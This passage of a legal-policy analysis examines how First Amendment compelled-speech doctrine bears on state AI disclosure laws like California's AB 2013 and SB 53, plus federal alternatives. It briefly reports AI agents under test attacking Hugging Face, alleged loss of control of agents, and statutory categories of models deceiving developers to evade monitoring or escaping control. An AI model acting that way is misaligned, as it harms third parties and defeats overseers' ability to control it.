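xAI is on firmer ground when it attacks Bernal's reliance on the Oregon case. Drug makers there report to a state agency, a difference that mattered to Koh herself, whereas AB 2013 makes developers address the public directly. LASST replies that Bernal cited her opinion for something else, her point that courts designed the usual tests of commercial speech for voluntary advertising and that those tests fit required statements poorly. That point applies just as well to a public summary. It would still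 lose much of its authority if the Supreme Court took the Oregon case and reversed, and LASST tells the court that its argument can rest on the Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions about cell phones and sugary drinks instead.

California asks for lenient review, calling the summaries "classic commercial speech" in its brief, as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). According to Popular AI, the state argues that the summaries help people compare systems and work out where a system's biases or limitations might come from. Mentioning bias carries some risk for the state, since Bernal rejected xAI's political reading partly because the statute never mentions it. The state's lawyers could reasonably mean a product defect, such as a medical model performing badly for patients who are missing from its data, but xAI will interpret the word politically.

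LASST filed its brief on July 22, 2026, with 28 scholars and civil society groups. It compares a training data summary to the list of ingredients on a food package, and notes that xAI's lawyer made the same comparison when defending the company's trade secrets before Bernal. The brief's most useful argument for California is that AB 2013 differs from the cancer warnings the Ninth Circuit has rejected. The state wrote those warnings, whereas AB 2013 lets the developer write its own summary and add an explanation if it fears that a figure will mislead customers. LASST also reports that xAI no longer argues that the summaries are non-factual or controversial. If so, xAI's appeal depends heavily on persuading the court not to apply Zauderer, because xAI has conceded much of what Zauderer would require the state to show.

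The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which often defends speakers against the government, filed a brief supporting California the same day. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed standard when a law promotes accurate information about commercial products, and finds no sign that AB 2013 unduly burdens xAI's speech. It adds that transparency laws help people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens". The reference to citizens may describe the law's value better than Bernal did, since few people will read a dataset summary before opening a chatbot. But it is less helpful to the state's case, because the more a disclosure serves public debate, the easier it is for xAI to argue that the speech isn't commercial.

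At the November 18 hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Nine days earlier, other Ninth Circuit judges had let California require companies to report their own emissions. The limit matters for AB 2013 because the law's list of twelve topics is not exhaustive. California could answer that Zauderer's conditions limit the power. Those conditions would rule out a demand for a company's political opinions, but they would do less to stop a legislature from adding many more factual questions. Forrest's question doesn't show how she will vote, since a judge who expects to uphold a law also needs to know how far the ruling would go.

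Bernal has paused the trial court case until the appeal is over. Developers must keep posting summaries in the meantime.

### How California could win and still lose ground

A ruling that applied strict scrutiny to AB 2013 would endanger nearly every AI disclosure law in the western states. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that xAI's opponents think such a ruling is unlikely. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at LASST, expects the courts to lean toward California, and a spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called xAI's chances "probably pretty low".

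A more plausible danger is that the Ninth Circuit upholds Bernal's decision and adopts his reasoning. xAI would lose, but intermediate scrutiny would become the test for factual disclosures about AI products.

For example, the law requires developers to state when they first used a dataset. Under Zauderer, the state could argue that the date helps customers judge how current a model is and that giving it is almost no burden, and the state would very likely win. Under Central Hudson, xAI could reply that the law already requires developers to say when they collected the data, which is a better guide to how current the model is. The state would then have to show what the date of first use adds, or lose that requirement. A company could challenge all twelve topics this way, along with every requirement in the next state's law.

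States can win such cases, as California did on emissions, but they now need studies or expert witnesses where a sensible explanation was once enough. Some of this may be good, because a legislature perhaps should not require a disclosure if it cannot explain its purpose. The burden is greatest for a new technology, because evidence that a disclosure helps customers usually comes from places that have already tried it. Delay also matters more, because developers replace their models so often that a summary delayed by two years may describe a system nobody uses. Transformer quotes Rashkovich's worry that repeated requests for injunctions would leave AI laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably".

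A three-judge panel generally cannot overrule an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, so to adopt Bernal's reasoning the judges would have to explain why the Berkeley ruling doesn't apply, perhaps by limiting it to health and safety. It would be easier to find that AB 2013 probably survives Central Hudson and leave open whether Zauderer applies, as the court did for emissions. District judges could then still choose whether to follow Bernal's approach.

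A ruling that upheld AB 2013 under the stricter test could, like the emissions ruling, stand even if the Supreme Court later narrowed Zauderer. California's safest result would be a ruling that the law passes both tests.

### The federal government's position

President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, less than three weeks before xAI sued. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. It also required the Commerce Department to identify state laws that the department considered onerous, including any that might force AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment.

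The order also asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, so the administration's complaint is partly about who sets the rules. The order does not declare required disclosure unconstitutional in general, and a president could not settle that question by order anyway. A federal standard would compel speech as much as AB 2013 does, and xAI could bring the same First Amendment claim against it.

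The order singled out Colorado's AI law, SB 24-205, which aims to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions. According to Government Technology, the law also requires impact assessments, disclosures and public summaries of risks. xAI sued to stop it on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side on April 24. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* calls the department's motion the administration's first step in court to limit state AI regulation.

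The Justice Department's own claim is that Colorado violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races or sexes, while excusing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. That claim does not involve compelled speech, so a victory on it would not help a developer that objected only to publishing a risk summary.

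xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general soon asked to pause the Colorado case because legislators might replace or amend the law before it took effect on June 30. On April 27, a magistrate judge shielded companies from penalties for any violation up to 14 days after a ruling on the preliminary injunction. As of late April, no judge had considered whether the law was constitutional.

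The Supreme Court has asked for the administration's views in PhRMA v. O'Day, the Oregon drug price case, so the administration will have to be more specific about compelled speech. It has reason to be careful, because supporting a reading of Zauderer that covers only misleading advertising would make it easier to challenge AB 2013, federal food labels, and any AI disclosure standard the Federal Communications Commission might write.

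## How the duties in frontier AI laws would fare

AB 2013 covers training data, while three newer state laws address the harm a model could do. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the largest developers to explain how they guard against catastrophes and to report serious incidents to the state. Nobody appears to have challenged any of the three in court by early December 2026, so the predictions below are all inferences from rulings on other laws.

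### What the three laws require

The laws follow the same template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. They apply to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Most of the demanding duties fall only on large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. All three define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that:

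- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
- carries out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight, or
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 came first, in September 2025. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework covers ten topics, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside evaluators and the security of its unreleased model weights. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

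Every frontier developer must also post a transparency report when it releases a model, with basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

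Other information goes only to the state. Normally every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and only large developers can be sued for them.

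The RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The amended text, which became law on March 27, 2026 (LegiPlex, 2026), has no such ban. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to consider further reporting and publication requirements.

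Illinois went furthest. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, is the first of these laws to require a yearly independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework and transparency rules. The developer must then post a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

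| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
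| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

These laws mostly require disclosure. None sets a safety level that models must reach, and a developer that files its paperwork and follows its own framework can release any model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. More states may copy the approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

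The main exceptions are the duty to follow the framework, the Illinois audit, and rules that stop developers from retaliating against employees who report dangers. New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate a frontier model there without registering, which means naming their owners and contacts and paying a share of the program's costs. An earlier version of SB 53 included annual third-party audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell 2025) reports that lobbying by the tech industry weakened the bill.

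### What SB 53 has changed so far

There is little public evidence that SB 53, the only one of the three laws in force, has changed how developers behave. The legislatures of California and New York both stated in their laws that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so a published framework is weak evidence of the law's effect, although a company that ignores its framework now risks a penalty. The public can't read the incident reports or the internal-use summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first yearly overview of incidents, with companies' names removed, isn't due until January 2027.

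SB 53's reporting requirement did not cover the most informative incident so far. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face described more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours, according to KQED. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reports. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

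The official's reading is plausible because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. A lawyer might have argued that the Hugging Face attack fit that last category, but the state evidently did not.

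California sued OpenAI on November 16 (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. If OpenAI did break its internal policies, SB 53 did not prevent it, though those policies may not be the ones in its published framework.

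### Sorting the duties

Earlier rulings suggest four questions about each duty: who receives the information, whether it is fact or prediction, whether it concerns the company's own conduct, and how closely it relates to a sale. The table gives rough answers for SB 53, and its last column shows where a court in the Ninth Circuit would probably start.

| Duty | Recipient | Facts or predictions | Company's own conduct? | Tie to a sale | Likely test |
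|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Public | Policies, with some judgments about danger | Yes | Weak | Central Hudson or strict scrutiny |
| Follow the framework | No one | Neither | Yes | Not relevant | None, if the court sees only conduct |
| Publish basic facts about a model | Public | Facts | Yes | Strong | Zauderer or Central Hudson |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | Public | Both | Yes | Moderate to weak | Probably strict scrutiny |
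| Report incidents | State | Mostly past facts | Yes | None | Unsettled |
| Report on internal use | State | Mostly predictions | Yes | None | Probably strict scrutiny |
| Make no false statements | Anyone | Either | Yes | Depends on the setting | None if commercial and misleading; otherwise a strict test |

Courts in New York and Illinois are bound by the rulings of other appeals courts and could classify the same duties differently. The pending AB 2013 appeal could also change the answers for California.

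**Duties to disclose basic facts** are the most likely to survive a challenge. A model's release date, supported languages and restrictions are clearly useful to customers choosing a model, and the developer already knows them. A challenger's best approach would be to make the state justify each item under Central Hudson. For example, it could question the benefit of requiring a report on the developer's website to include that website's address. But the burden is so slight that the state should win even then.

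**Safety frameworks.** California's best argument is that a framework is a company policy. In X Corp., the Ninth Circuit blocked the content moderation reports required by AB 587 but suggested that a state could make platforms disclose their existing moderation policies, as Sokhansanj and Arnold note.

A developer would reply that SB 53 requires it to adopt a policy as well as disclose one. The developer could cite the Ninth Circuit's rejection of California's child-risk assessments and of SB 261's climate risk reports. The climate ruling is more worrying for California because the court blocked the whole reporting duty, not just the forecasts.

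California can distinguish both. The assessments about children required businesses to judge which speech was harmful. The climate reports were about what droughts and new laws might do to a company, whereas a safety framework is about what the company's own product might do to other people. This difference brings a framework closer to the emissions figures that survived. It helps most with topics such as cybersecurity and internal governance, where the developer mainly describes its procedures, and less with the thresholds, because a developer must judge which capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk" before setting one.

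**Risk assessments.** A published assessment states a conclusion about a particular model as well as describing procedures. The developer's best argument is that it must form an opinion on a disputed scientific question and then publish it. The state would answer that the developer chose the method and reached the conclusion itself, and that the summary only reports both accurately. The state could add that the report is due when the model goes on the market, and that a bank building a service on the model would want to know whether the model attacks other computers. I expect this argument to be persuasive as to some business customers but not ordinary chatbot users.

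**Audits.** Illinois's audit duty may be harder to defend than anything in SB 53. The developer must post an outside auditor's findings on whether it has complied with the law, including any material failures, and can't reword them. Illinois could compare this to the audited accounts that listed companies publish, which investors rely on because management did not write the auditor's opinion. But the state also receives a redacted copy of the report, so a judge applying strict scrutiny would probably ask why Illinois doesn't post it itself.

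**Incident reports.** A court that insists on a link to a sale would start from strict scrutiny. The state would cite Sindel and Full Value, which upheld requirements to report to federal agencies. A developer must report the date, a short description, and the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The requirement to give reasons is the most open to challenge, because it can force a developer to state a judgment that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The state still has a good chance of winning under any test, because preventing deaths is a compelling interest, the report is confidential, and often only the developer knows what happened.

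**Internal-use summaries.** This duty is the furthest from a sale, because a model that a developer uses only internally has no customers. It also calls for judgments about danger, as did the confidential child-risk reports that failed strict scrutiny. Under Judge Koh's preferred approach to government reports, the summaries would not face strict scrutiny. If a court did apply it, California could argue that its method is narrow because the state requires only a summary, keeps it from the public, and has no other way to learn about a danger inside a company's computers.

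**Following the framework.** A rule that a company must do what it has promised regulates conduct, and the First Amendment normally does little to limit such rules. The developer's best objection is that it made the promise only because the state forced it to. If a court struck down the duty to publish, California could invoke the law's severability clause to try to keep the duties to write a framework and comply with it. The state would then have to enforce a document it might never have seen. A developer could also object that requiring some safeguards regulates expression, because they change what its model tells users.

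SB 53's ban on false statements restricts speech instead of compelling it. Misleading commercial speech gets no protection under Central Hudson, so the state would have a strong case against a sales brochure that invented a safety test. It would have a weaker case against an executive's opinion article about AI risk, because the First Amendment has no general exception for falsehoods. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on lying about military medals. SB 53 excuses a statement only if it was reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who sincerely but unreasonably dismissed catastrophic risk could therefore expose the company to a penalty, and a court might limit the rule to commercial statements to avoid that result.

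### A model report in six lines

Suppose a large developer posts this report in California:

1. We released the model on March 1, 2027, and it supports 30 languages.
2. Customers may not use it to develop weapons.
3. An outside laboratory tested it for ten days before release.
4. It completed 9 of the 40 tasks in our simulated cyberattack.
5. We conclude that it cannot carry out a major cyberattack without human help.
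6. Our safeguards make a catastrophe very unlikely.

The first two lines are basic product facts and should survive. The third is a fact about the developer's own conduct that anyone with the developer's records could check. It is less closely connected to a sale, but business customers may well prefer a model that outsiders have tested.

Line 4 is a past result, while line 5 is a judgment about what the model can do now. Another laboratory could test that judgment, so it is easier to defend than a forecast of climate policy. But the evidence is a simulation, and experts could read the same score differently. A court that follows the climate ruling closely could apply strict scrutiny to line 5 and a milder test to line 4.

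SB 53 probably doesn't require line 6. It requires a summary of the developer's assessments and their results, but not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is unless the assessments contain one. A developer that added the line voluntarily would have no compelled-speech claim, but the ban on misleading statements would apply.

Much would depend on whether the judges considered each part of the report separately. SB 53 lists the basic facts in one paragraph and the risk summaries in another, so a court could easily block the summaries and keep the basic facts. Separating line 4 from line 5 would be harder. If the judges treated the summaries as they treated SB 261, they would block lines 3 and 4 along with line 5.

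### Public safety and the link to a sale

The people these laws protect are mostly not the developer's customers. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help make a virus, many of the people who fell ill would never have used the chatbot, and they could not have protected themselves by choosing a different one. Preventing that kind of harm is a much stronger state interest than helping consumers compare products. But courts review commercial speech leniently because it informs buyers, so the more a state relies on public safety to justify requiring a report, the harder it is to explain why the report counts as commercial speech.

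California could defend SB 53 on grounds other than preventing catastrophes, because the law's findings also mention protecting consumers and promoting competition. Illinois's law has no findings, and its sponsor described the aim as putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats. A state could also argue that investors need to know about a danger that might ruin the company. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument for disclosing a company's own emissions but rejected it for climate risk reports, so the argument would probably do more to support disclosure of test results than of conclusions about risk.

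If a court finds that the disclosure isn't linked closely enough to a sale, the state has to pass strict scrutiny. It would have a better chance than most governments do, because few interests are more compelling than preventing mass deaths. The difficulty would be showing that the law is narrowly tailored. A developer would argue that California doesn't need to make it publish its risk assessments, because the state could run its own tests or read the assessments in confidence. SB 53 supports that argument, since it already lets developers submit confidential summaries for models used internally.

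The state's best answer is that publication lets outsiders find mistakes that an emergency services office might miss. The Hugging Face attack supports this, because outside investigators supplied much of what the public knows about it. The attack also helps the state meet NIFLA's requirement that the harm be more than hypothetical, at least for cyberattacks. A challenger would cite the same attack to argue that SB 53 doesn't work, since it never triggered a report. That is a fair criticism of the incident rules, but it has little bearing on published assessments, which serve a different purpose.

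### Frameworks in the developer's own terms

Supporters of these laws can reply that the laws don't dictate what developers say. The California State Assembly (2025) noted in a committee analysis that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only makes developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The state chose the terms of AB 587 and the glyphosate warning, but under SB 53 a developer that considers the danger small can say so.

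The reply is good but incomplete. The state still chose the ten topics and defined catastrophic risk, and part of that definition, a model escaping human control, may strike some developers as science fiction. The committee's phrase "whether and how" also implies more freedom than the statute gives, since a large developer must write a framework and describe how it "approaches" each topic. A developer could perhaps comply with California's law by explaining that it does little about loss of control because it thinks the danger is remote. That would be harder under New York's RAISE Act, which requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics.

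Letting developers choose their own terms therefore answers the objection that the state is making them take its side. It is a weaker answer to the objection that they must publish an opinion at all, and it doesn't connect that opinion to a sale. A court concerned mainly about the government imposing an orthodoxy would probably uphold the frameworks, but a court that followed the climate ruling could apply strict scrutiny even if it accepted that every word was the developer's own.

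## Regulating conduct instead of requiring disclosure

Judges who block a disclosure rule often suggest that the government regulate the underlying conduct instead. The Ninth Circuit told California that it could limit emissions directly. When the Supreme Court struck down federal limits on advertising drugs that pharmacies mix to order in 2002, it suggested that Congress could cap the amount each pharmacy sold. A sales cap would probably cost pharmacies more than an advertising limit. If legislatures follow such suggestions, companies that win compelled-speech cases may end up more heavily regulated than before.

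This argument against business challengers has four premises:

1. A legislature that loses a disclosure rule still wants to address the problem.
2. It has the votes for a direct rule.
3. It knows enough to write one.
4. The direct rule survives First Amendment claims of its own.

If the legislature wants to act but can't, the challengers escape regulation altogether, which is probably what they hoped for.

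The drug case did end in heavier regulation, but only eleven years after the Court ruled out a lighter rule, and it took a disaster to get Congress to act. In 2012, contaminated injections from a Massachusetts pharmacy caused a meningitis outbreak that killed more than 60 people. The next year, Congress created a new category of federally inspected drug mixers.

### Votes for direct rules

Federal policymakers have moved quickly toward direct rules on AI. In 2025, Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supported a proposal to override AI-specific state laws and replace them with what LawAI, a legal research group, calls "essentially nothing". In July 2026, he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which combined published safety frameworks with yearly audits.

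By early December, Congress had three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Revised version of the July bill | Bill announced December 3 | Discussion draft, December 2 |
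| Main backers | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Release of a new model | Government can block it | Needs approval first | Must meet federal standards; government can block it |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff inside the companies |

The FRONTIER Act is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and let the government require limits on how fast models improve. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

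None of the three is close to becoming law. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, so only the SAFE AI draft has a Republican backer. Committees approved 11 other or earlier AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Supporters of these proposals mostly point to accidents, and the proposals don't seem to have come from court rulings on disclosure. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act after AI agents attacked Hugging Face. In a September letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition told senators that voluntary transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding standards.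 Disclosure can therefore lead to heavier rules even when no court strikes it down, because it may reveal a danger or disappoint the people who relied on it.

The executive branch can also act without a new law. An executive order of June 2, 2026 ruled out mandatory licensing before release. The same month, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The Cato Institute says that Anthropic responded by blocking its newest models for all users. No disclosure law has affected a developer nearly as much. In December, Hashim and colleagues described the MONITOR Act's approval system as effectively a formal version of what the administration was already doing.

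States have fewer alternatives to disclosure rules. California dropped a yearly audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that banned releasing certain models, but the amended version that became law leaves out the ban. If a court struck down the remaining requirements, neither state would necessarily adopt stricter ones.

A developer that fears federal licensing has a good reason not to challenge state disclosure laws. But a single company can sue, and its competitors would also have to live with whatever replaced the law. Developers can also lobby against heavier rules. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim says the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

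### Writing a rule without the facts

Regulators would struggle to write a safety standard for a product that only its maker understands. The coalition letter asks the government to set binding standards for the most advanced models, yet it says that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what those models can do.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the difficulty of regulating conduct. It defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits, and the worst accident would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of that accident is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at one in a hundred the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails.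 Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the chance of such an accident with a new model.

The bill doesn't specify how to estimate the chance. Instead, private organizations would propose their own tests when applying for a federal license to assess developers. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, defends private verifiers by arguing that adequate tests "don't exist yet". That is a good reason to let methods change, but it also means Congress would be delegating a decision that nobody yet knows how to make well.

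The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate bill, would set up a federal testing program partly to give Congress data for later regulation. Even rules about reporting can take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

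Legislators can write some direct rules with much less information. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). Congress doesn't need to estimate the odds of a catastrophe to decide that developers should be able to turn off their systems, though an agency would still have to check that the controls work.

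Direct regulation can therefore work without public disclosure, but it can fail for lack of information. The federal proposals mostly combine direct regulation with disclosure. The FRONTIER Act's July text would require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the SAFE AI outline also includes frameworks and incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The First Amendment applies to Congress as much as to California, so a ruling that endangered SB 53's requirement to publish frameworks would also endanger the disclosure requirements in the federal proposals.

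### First Amendment claims against direct rules

Some opponents of compelled disclosure also object to direct rules. FIRE urges legislators to rely on existing laws against fraud, defamation and other illegal conduct instead of requiring disclaimers. It also opposes making developers broadly liable in advance for what their models might produce. These positions are consistent because FIRE wants the law to punish people who misuse AI rather than the developers. A state that replaced a disclosure rule with broad developer liability would therefore still face FIRE's objection.

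A broader objection is that models themselves are protected speech. The strongest appellate support for it is Junger v. Daley (2000), in which the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Regulators' best authority is Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), in which the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but applied intermediate scrutiny. It upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did. Corley fits model weights better, since people don't read billions of numbers for their ideas. Courts have settled less about a model's output. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns that without protection the government could dictate what models say, and criticizes an early ruling that doubted whether "words strung together by an LLM are speech".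 The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) raises the question of who, if anyone, is speaking when a chatbot talks to a child. If courts gave models full protection, required approval would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it is published. Courts distrust prior restraints more than almost any other speech regulation, so the MONITOR Act could be harder to defend than SB 53.

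The purpose of a rule will probably matter more than whether it applies to an AI model. A requirement to secure model weights against thieves is unrelated to ideas, while a requirement to make a chatbot politically neutral is plainly about them. Rules against helping users build weapons fall in between because they change what the model tells people, but the government can argue that their purpose is to prevent crime.

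### Liability

Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, because injured people can sue them for damages. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's draft that would make such suits easier.

Lawsuits can produce detailed information, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents and make its employees testify. These orders compel people to speak, but courts have long accepted them as necessary to decide cases. But most of the information comes out after the harm, and a settlement can keep it private. Liability is also a weak deterrent for the worst disasters, since a developer can't pay more than it owns.

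Liability can reintroduce compelled warnings, because a developer that can be held liable for failing to warn users about a danger must warn them or risk paying damages. Courts treat damages awards as government action under the First Amendment, so a developer could object to an award for omitting a disputed warning much as Monsanto objected to the glyphosate label.

### Approval before release

Under an approval system, the regulator gets the information it requires in an application, since a company that wants to sell its model has a strong incentive to supply it. But the public may learn only that the regulator approved the model.

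An application consists of statements, and a developer would have to give its opinion that its model is safe. The government could still defend the application more easily than a standalone report, because it helps an agency decide whether to allow a sale. Drug makers submit long applications to the Food and Drug Administration on this basis. SB 53's risk summaries are harder to defend because they are only loosely connected to any rule about what a developer may release, and requiring an application would largely fix that weakness.

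This gives legislators an odd incentive to pair a reporting duty with a ban on selling without approval. The ban could make the duty easier to defend against a compelled-speech challenge, although it burdens the developer far more than the report does. This is the best support for the claim that compelled-speech doctrine favors heavier regulation, but it holds only if courts treat releasing a model as conduct.

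### Required testing

The compelled-speech problem is smallest when the government runs the tests, because the developer provides the model and officials observe and describe the results themselves. If the developer must run the tests and report the scores, the law compels speech, though mostly factual speech.

According to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Senate bill would make developers disclose materials such as code, training data and model weights to the testing program. A company giving these up would worry more about theft than about having to express an opinion, and it might bring a trade secrets claim.

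Mandatory testing doesn't have to give the government a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed an OpenAI proposal to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, evaluate models before release. Under it, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. Such a rule would put little burden on developers, but the evaluations wouldn't reveal much if CAISI lacked the staff to keep up with new models.

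### Confidential reporting

Confidential reports are still compelled speech, so they only partly avoid the doctrine. Courts have more readily accepted requirements to report facts than requirements to give opinions.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines incidents to include unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control of a model, without SB 53's requirement that death or injury follow. A developer can usually determine whether someone copied its weights without judging the danger to the public. The broader definition might also have covered the Hugging Face attack, which California did not consider reportable.

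### Inspection and evaluators inside companies

Government evaluators who work inside a company can read its records and test models that it uses only internally. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations resident inspectors at power plants.

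Inspection compels little speech because the company mainly has to provide access. Answering an inspector's questions is speech, but it resembles giving evidence. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, is a more serious obstacle. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to contest a police demand for guest records before being punished for refusing. It said it had recognized only four industries as so closely regulated that they had no reasonable expectation of privacy. An AI inspection law would need similar protections or a strong argument that AI belongs with those industries.

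Inspectors could also use their access to influence what models say. The Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman's *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* treats past government inspection of unreleased models as part of a censorship campaign. The danger is real when the inspecting agency can also block a release, because a developer may agree to an informal request that the agency has no right to make. The Supreme Court held unanimously in NRA v. Vullo (2024) that officials may not use regulatory threats to suppress views they dislike, but a company that needs the agency's approval soon may not want to sue.

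Inspection comes closest to replacing published risk assessments if the agency publishes what its evaluators find. The government would then be speaking for itself, as courts have repeatedly recommended, and it would have the test results that an outside agency lacks. But officials would decide whether to publish, and they may have reasons not to. Cato complained that the administration gave no public explanation when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. A request for the evaluators' findings under the federal Freedom of Information Act could still be denied under the law's exemption for trade secrets.

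## EU disclosure duties as a substitute

The First Amendment restricts only American governments, so the European Union can require OpenAI or Google to publish information that California might be unable to compel. Anyone in California can read that information online. If US courts struck down state disclosure laws, Americans might still get some of the same facts through European law.

### What the AI Act requires

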